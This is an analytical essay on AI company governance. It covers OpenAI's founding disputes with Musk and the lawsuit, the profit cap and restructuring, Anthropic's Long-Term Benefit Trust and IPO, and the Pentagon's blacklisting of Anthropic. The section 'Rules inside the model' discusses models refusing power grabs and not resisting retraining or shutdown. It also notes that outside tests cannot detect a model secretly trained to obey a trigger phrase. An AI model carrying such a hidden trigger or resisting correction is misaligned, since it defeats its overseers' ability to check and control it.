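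According to OpenAI, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50 to 60%. In an email that September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 his four directors would have 25% of the influence, the least he said he was comfortable with. If everyone else on such a board opposed them, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

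Musk's draft also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, which makes the 25% less modest than it looks on its own. If he had filled his four seats on a board of seven, any two of his appointees could have kept newcomers out and preserved his majority. The founders could have blocked newcomers too, but that would only have left Musk in charge. Musk may have sincerely expected to lose control quickly, but his terms did not require him to.

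On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", in which they admitted they had been afraid to raise their concerns earlier. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he told them he hated the job. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

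In their email, Sutskever and Brockman were willing to grant that Musk meant what he said, but they objected to a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he later chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power over him. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on its way to AGI, so the threat to leave would lose its force just when they needed it.

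In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments, because they did not understand what he was trying to optimize. They couldn't see why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They also credited him with holding firm on who would control AGI when they were ready to drop the matter. But Altman seems to have wanted the post that Musk was claiming, so resisting Musk served both the mission and his own ambition. OpenAI's commentary quotes the worries about Musk but not those about Altman, though it reproduces the full email.

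Musk also had grounds for complaint, because he had given money to a charity whose staff were now bargaining over shares in a company that would grow out of it. He replied the same day that he had had enough. They could start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". A donor in that position might want control simply to protect what he had paid for. It is harder to argue that Musk objected to profit itself, since in November 2015 he had suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

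Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google, and he left the next month. In December 2018 he wrote that, without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering beside DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%". In March 2019, eighteen months after Altman's reply, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit.

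### Four ways an aim can fail

A stated aim can be a poor guide to what happens because the speaker never held it, later gave it up, came to interpret it in a convenient way, or stayed true to it but could not achieve it. Outsiders often call all four hypocrisy, but the evidence for each is different.

Nobody in the emails calls OpenAI's mission a pretense. This is some evidence of sincerity, because people tend to be franker in private. But Altman was writing to a donor he hoped to win, and everyone involved knew that a noble aim was useful. Altman reported his recruits joking that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side, and Brockman in 2018 described the moral high ground as "our biggest tool". Either a sincere or a cynical founder could have written that, and the emails would show insincerity only if someone had been careless enough to admit it in writing.

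The emails are much better at showing when a plan changed. In April 2016, replying to a *New York Times* columnist's question, Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Less than a year and a half later, he was asking for initial control of OpenAI. Altman and Brockman went from a nonprofit to a for-profit subsidiary. The emails don't settle whether the aim itself had changed in either case. Musk could say that temporary control was a means to wide distribution, and Altman could say that OpenAI needed investors' money to stay competitive.

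Such replies may be honest, which makes a convenient interpretation hard to detect. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Two months later Brockman drafted a fairly candid statement for *Wired* that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous technology, but the draft didn't mention recruitment. Sutskever's safety argument may well have been correct. It also allowed OpenAI to be open while openness attracted staff and to stop later, so an outsider can't tell from the decision which reason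 mattered more.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote in their "Honest Thoughts" email that they had realized the prospect of a financial return in two or three years was influencing their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their own shares were good enough. Both apparently still believed in OpenAI's mission at the time.

The emails provide almost no evidence about whether a faithfully held aim would have worked. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a single company from controlling AGI. Several companies now compete at the frontier of AI development. The founders may have succeeded, but it is equally consistent with the evidence that DeepMind would have had rivals anyway and OpenAI made everyone hurry. We would need to know what would have happened without OpenAI to decide between these explanations.

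Knowing that a leader is sincere removes only one of the four dangers. If the leader's aim may change, outsiders need commitments that survive the change. If the leader may interpret the aim conveniently, someone else must have the authority to decide what it means. If the leader keeps the aim but it has little effect, changes are needed outside the company, such as a rule that also binds its rivals.

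### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The lawsuit could have settled one part of this, whether the founders had made a binding promise and broken it. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had misused assets given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and had profited from this unfairly (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft, an early investor, of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

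In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that a jury should decide whether Altman had promised Musk that he would keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The jury did not decide that question, because on May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, its nine members found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had already begun to hear evidence on remedies, and Daniel Schrager of the *Daily Journal* reports that the clerk interrupted an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

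Jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that they concluded Musk had known enough to sue years earlier. They did not decide whether Altman made the promise, whether it created a charitable trust or whether anyone broke it. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its mission, nor does it support Musk's statement afterwards that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

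Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that this would be difficult because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. But Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), points out that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. If Musk won an appeal about the deadline, a court would still have to try the merits of his case.

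The deadline for suing makes it harder for courts to hold developers to their promises. A company may move away from its aims in small steps, each with a plausible reason. Someone who sues after the first step has a weak case, but by the time the direction is obvious, the deadline may have passed.

### What an outsider can check

A mission statement is weak evidence of founders' intentions because selfish founders have nearly as much reason to publish one as well-meaning founders do. Suppose that 95% of well-meaning founders and 80% of selfish ones would promise to benefit humanity. Someone who was 50% confident that the founders meant well should then be only 54% confident after hearing the promise. If 60% of well-meaning founders but only 20% of selfish ones would accept a firm limit on their own power, seeing them accept it should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 75%. These percentages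 are invented, but they illustrate why conduct that would be unlikely if the stated aim were false is better evidence than the statement itself.

People's demands in a negotiation are evidence of their intentions because each demand puts the deal at risk. Musk said he did not want to control AGI, but he pressed for a majority stake, four board seats and the job of chief executive, and walked away when he did not get them. His worry about his donations explains part of this, but not why he needed everyone to know that he was in charge. By the same test, Altman's shifting reasons for wanting to be chief executive count somewhat against him.

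What people give up also shows their priorities, but only if the sacrifice bears on the motive in question. OpenAI's early researchers gave up a lot of money. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, while the founding team received $275,000 and a small share of Y Combinator stock. This is good evidence about the researchers' motives, but they weren't the people bargaining for control. Altman wrote in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, and Musk turned down shares in it several times after he had left. Refusing money is evidence against greed, but it is weak evidence about whether someone wants power, because a person who mainly wants power may find money easy to refuse.

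At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer applied this check to Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that she asked the jurors why he had launched xAI as a for-profit company if he truly believed that AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit. The question is fair, but it doesn't refute his complaint, because someone can object to turning a charity into a business without objecting to openly starting one.

The most useful check on a stated intention is whether people accept limits before they hold power, because control becomes harder to give up as it grows. OpenAI, which was an idea in an email in 2015, was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). But an early limit is also easy to promise, so its details matter. Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good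 of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. By November the plan was for the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board itself elected.

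Both plans relied on the founders to restrain one another. This was better than no restraint, and it helped in 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk's terms. But neither plan gave anyone outside the group a vote or a way to enforce the rules. An outsider judging such a limit should ask who can enforce it and whether the people it binds can later remove it. OpenAI's founders accepted a real limit when they placed the company under a nonprofit board, and Musk's complaint was that they later restructured the company so that the board no longer had sole control.

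## Whether a company's rules hold its aims in place

Leaders who mean well can bind themselves and their successors by writing their aims into a charter, a contract or the company's ownership structure. An outsider can judge such a rule by asking who can change it, who can remove the people who enforce it, who can sue if the company breaks it, and who loses money if the company keeps it. The rule is weak if the same group is the answer to most of these questions. For example, if a chief executive can amend a promise, dismiss its enforcers and earn more by breaking it, the promise lasts only while the chief executive supports it.

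Even when a company's rules look legally strong, people who stand to lose enough money may find a way around a rule they cannot formally change. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only Ben & Jerry's had let guardians of a mission who chose their own successors overrule investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts what happened. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months, though other causes may have contributed. Unilever could not easily remove the directors, but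 in 2022 it gave the partner permanent rights anyway, and it later got rid of its ice cream business.

### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. If every developer kept such a promise, the race would be much less dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it can rewrite the charter. Its investors could lose most of their money if it kept the promise. An ordinary citizen who thought OpenAI had broken the promise would probably have no grounds to sue, because the charter is not a contract with anyone.

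The profit cap was more definite. When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it limited first-round investors to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* welcomes the cap because it left open the possibility that AGI would not automatically concentrate power, but criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how it would distribute the money above the cap.

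The cap was also easy to loosen. Investors and staff with shares gained from a higher cap, and the people who might have received the excess had no vote, so only the nonprofit's board could block an increase. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 600-fold within ten years.

### The removal of Altman in November 2023

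On paper, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had strong power to enforce its aims, because investors could neither outvote nor remove them. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. According to Gioino, safety concerns reportedly played a part. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

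*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal of Altman's firing to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Neither had a vote, but together they could make the board's decision unworkable, because Microsoft provided OpenAI's computers and could offer the staff jobs. Microsoft and many of the staff also stood to lose money from the decision, as many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff may not have acted for the money, since many admired Altman and the board barely explained its decision.

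Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They dismissed Altman because they thought he could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left. Some of those researchers might have left anyway. Altman did return without his seat on the board, however, and regained it only in March 2024, after a law firm had investigated. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board therefore had enough power to force an inquiry, but not to choose the chief executive.

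### What the nonprofit received in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap. It turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and gave investors and staff ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, valued this stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI called this addition significant but didn't give a number.

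We can compare what the nonprofit gets from growth under the two arrangements. Let $V$ be all the money that OpenAI ever distributes, and $C$ the most that investors and staff could have claimed under their caps. If they collect in full before the nonprofit receives anything, the nonprofit gets $V - C$ under the cap, or nothing if $V$ is smaller than $C$. Under the present arrangement it gets $0.26V$. The two are equal when

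$$V - C = 0.26V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35C.$$

The table assumes that $C$ is $1 trillion, the most that $10 billion of investment could return under a 100-fold cap. This figure is illustrative, because OpenAI's later investors had different terms.

| Total distributed | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
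| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

Under the old rule, the nonprofit would have received none of each extra dollar of profit until investors reached their caps, and all of it after that. Under the new rule, it receives 26 cents of each extra dollar throughout, leaving aside the possible extra shares. The nonprofit therefore gained in ordinary commercial futures but gave up most of the money it would have received if AI transforms the economy, which is the case the cap was for. Selling new shares lowers the 26% over time, but this hardly moves the break-even point, which would be $1.25C$ at 20%.

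OpenAI can reply that nobody would have paid for its data centers under a profit cap, and that a quarter of a huge company is worth more than all the excess profits of a failed one. Fried partly agrees. He told Gioino that after the founders chose a nonprofit, the need for funds determined each later step, and that the outcome was about the best possible under those constraints. If so, the rule did not hold the company's aims in place, because OpenAI gave it up when it became expensive.

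The OpenAI Foundation kept its control over the company. It appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that bear on safety. The weakness is in enforcement. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly oversee themselves. By Fried's account, Altman selected the present board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated the terms and can enforce them, but they could also agree to relax them. If the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to do so.

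### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told all of them that it could not. This was good news for investors, but the public might want to know what the people responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission could do instead.

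Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who designed the trust, explains that the number of these directors was to increase in stages. It is now four out of seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026, they added the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the national security specialist Richard Fontaine. One place remained vacant.

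*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence Claude mainly by choosing the people who supervise the executives. Vacancies can weaken that influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the trustees had no majority until they filled the seat.

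Anthropic changed the balance of control again when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more stock does not dilute those votes, so people who buy shares on the stock market get a financial stake but very little control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

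The founders also gained a way to contest one of the trust's four board seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust nominates a director for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee under an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rule that its members be independent.

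Suppose the trustees wanted to replace all four of their directors to stop a product launch that the founders favored. They could replace three, but if the committee objected to their choice for the fourth seat, the staff would decide who held the majority, because the founders elect another three directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. At OpenAI the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote, which is more orderly, but they would still be judging a decision that could lower the value of their own shares.

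Investors also have the more drastic power to change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as writing that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic has confirmed that this does not require the trustees' consent. The size of the required supermajority matters a great deal, but loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation from the *Wall Street Journal*, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

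It also matters whether the founders' new votes count toward the supermajority. If they count, a hypothetical two-thirds threshold would let the founders block any attempt to end the trust, and they could end it themselves with about a third of the other votes. If they don't count, outside investors could end it against the founders' wishes. Someone outside the company who doesn't know which rule applies can't tell whose support the trust needs to survive.

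Fried thinks that investors' power to end the trust makes it workable, because trustees who fear removal will push for the mission without going too far. That is a sensible way to avoid another Ben & Jerry's, but it also makes the trust weakest when safety would cost investors the most, which is when the public needs it. Investors may well become impatient. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, likewise expects the sale to put increasing pressure on the structure.

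The courts offer the public little help. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, and Delaware law lets only shareholders sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL mentions, 2% would be $30 billion, so the share sale made it far easier for shareholders to sue. People whom Claude harms still cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough stock, and judges generally accept any informed and reasonable balance of interests that disinterested directors strike. Directors who want to sacrifice profit for safety therefore have a good legal defense, but the law rarely forces reluctant directors to do so.

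KSL reports that the structure will change again once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for anyone to take over the board quickly, and the trust would be the dominant power. This at least addresses the problem of successors, who would not be bound by a promise from the present leaders. Mowshowitz observes, however, that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

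### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to obtain a binding rule after selling their company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported that year in the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2023, it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

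The founders' sincerity could not help them much, because Google owned the company, employed its staff, paid for its computers and stood to lose by letting it go. Independence might not have given the public any control, because it would have moved power from Google's executives to DeepMind's leaders and whichever trustees they accepted. The founders' best chance of getting such a rule was in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

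### Rules inside the model

A developer can also train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude must not assist any person or group trying to take extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. This is one of a few hard constraints, which Claude should never break whatever the instructions or arguments. Claude should refuse such help even to Anthropic, as a soldier or official might refuse to help a tyrant. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to the people gaining power, and whether they act openly.

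OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, treats the subject more as a matter of company policy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of AI and to not letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or undermining participation in civic life. The models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's basic rules come before the instructions of businesses and users. This protects the public against a customer who wants help with a coup, but it offers less protection against OpenAI's own leadership, which can change the basic rules.

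Anthropic can change its constitution too. It also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if the company is behaving very badly. In that case, Claude should stop helping and become passive. This policy avoids building an AI that resists correction by good people, but it lets Anthropic respond to a refusal by training a version of Claude that obeys.

The rule still has some value. Retraining the model takes time, computing power and engineers who may ask what it is for, so a plotter inside the company would need more accomplices than if the model obeyed from the start. Publishing the rule also lets employees and journalists compare it with what the company does. The rule does more to expose a violation than to prevent one, and only if someone is paying attention.

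Outsiders can only partly check that a model follows such rules. If testers ask a public model for help with an illegitimate seizure of power in 300 varied ways and it refuses every time, they can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar requests. But they would learn little about whether someone had secretly trained a model to obey after a particular phrase, since they would have to guess the phrase. They would also learn nothing about models that the company keeps for itself. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it trains some others for specialized uses. Insiders who wanted to misuse a developer's AI would presumably choose a model that outsiders have never tested.

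### Staff as a check

Employees can see much of what outsiders can't, and together they can be stronger than a board. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees forced the board to reinstate the chief executive by threatening to quit. A few employees who want to restrain a chief executive have less power, because a company can replace them much more easily than it can replace 700.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating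 with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be largely true. A rule against sharing sensitive information is reasonable, because a company has to protect some secrets and the theft of model weights or research methods would itself be a safety problem. The researchers may have broken the rule while doing what they understood to be their work. Outsiders can't easily judge the case, because OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Either way, other employees have learned that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, and some will be more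 cautious. Legal protection for employees who report dangers to a regulator would help, because someone other than the employer would then decide whether a disclosure was justified.

AI may weaken this check further, because the more research it does, the less a company loses when its researchers walk out.

### Whether the rules are decoration

A skeptic can make a strong case that such rules are mostly for show. OpenAI's board lost to the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI dropped its profit cap when the cap got in the way of raising money, and DeepMind's founders never got the rule they wanted. Fried and Reiter see a conflict in the design itself, because OpenAI and Anthropic each raise billions of dollars from people who want profits and then let others decide how much profit to give up. They also note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not copy the arrangement when they left OpenAI and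 founded their own companies. Gioino counts three companies with such an arrangement, including Ben & Jerry's, and Anthropic is the only one whose guardians have not yet lost a major fight.

Fried describes Anthropic's structure as untested. The years without an open dispute are weak evidence of whether its trust works, because outsiders would see no conflict either way. Executives may be avoiding proposals that they expect the trust's directors to reject, in which case the trust is working, or everybody may know that the trust is powerless. A published case in which the trust's directors had stopped or delayed something profitable would be much better evidence.

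OpenAI is one such case, although its board was not responsible for it. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have kept a shareholding but given up control of the business. In May 2025 it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's lawsuit and public criticism from former employees added pressure, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit. But they had a legal ground for objecting only because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity ten years earlier. That early choice changed a decision worth hundreds of billions of dollars, against the wishes of the people then running the company.

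The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the legal right to, but they depended on Microsoft's computers and on the staff's willingness to keep working. The attorneys general did not need anything from OpenAI and could have taken it to court.

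## Whether rivals and governments can undo a developer's choices

Outsiders other than attorneys general can also undo a developer's choices, and Anthropic faced several in 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing two uses of Claude, and an export-control order led it to switch off two models. When it delayed training its next model, its rivals kept working. In each case, we can ask what would have been different if Anthropic had wanted something else.

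### The Pentagon's demand

The Department of Defense began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

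The government did more than switch suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth named Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

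Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it prohibited the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, and in domestic surveillance because that violates fundamental rights. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, dropping the two prohibitions would have changed little about how the military used Claude in the near future. The dispute was over who would decide if the Pentagon changed its mind. Anthropic's contract gave it a share of control, since it could hold the Pentagon to the two limits even if the Pentagon no longer agreed with them.

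### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The case in San Francisco also covered the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the first designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the second designation while they consider it |
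| August 27 | San Francisco | Lin strikes down the first designation and blocks both bans |
| September 25 | Washington | The same three judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |

In April the Washington judges weighed the harm on each side. According to MeriTalk, they saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side. On the other side, judges would be managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The decision was interim, so it did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

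Lin based her August ruling on the government's motives, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Part of her evidence was that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the government's lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot inspect them as it would hardware.

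That argument did better at the federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. In their majority opinion in September, they accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, and they rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

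The worry about black boxes is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of large AI models. Anthropic differed from the others in its two prohibitions and its willingness to enforce them. The September decision therefore means that, at least under this law, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's openly stated limits as a security risk.

The September decision may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out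 of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for other work.

### Whether a company should limit an army

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. Thayer (2026) makes a calmer version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon's position. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

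Besides the practical argument, there is a democratic one. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut off its funding, but neither chose Amodei. Austin's complaint that nobody elected Altman also applies to an executive whose limits we like. A rule that lets Anthropic forbid autonomous weapons would also let another company forbid the defense of an ally it dislikes.

This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to be free to buy from someone else, but a weak one for barring contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Anthropic did roughly that, although it wanted to keep the rest of the contract.

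"All lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does. If no statute clearly forbids using AI to assemble a profile of every citizen from commercial data, a promise to stay within the law would still allow it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that people's privacy should not depend on companies' choices. A contract term can disappear when the company changes its mind, loses the contract or gets a new chief executive, whereas a statute against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

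The foundation's point counts against both sides, because it gives citizens reason to be glad that Anthropic refused but not to rely on another refusal. It also addresses the democratic objection, since voters can remove the members of Congress who would set the limit.

### What the refusal changed

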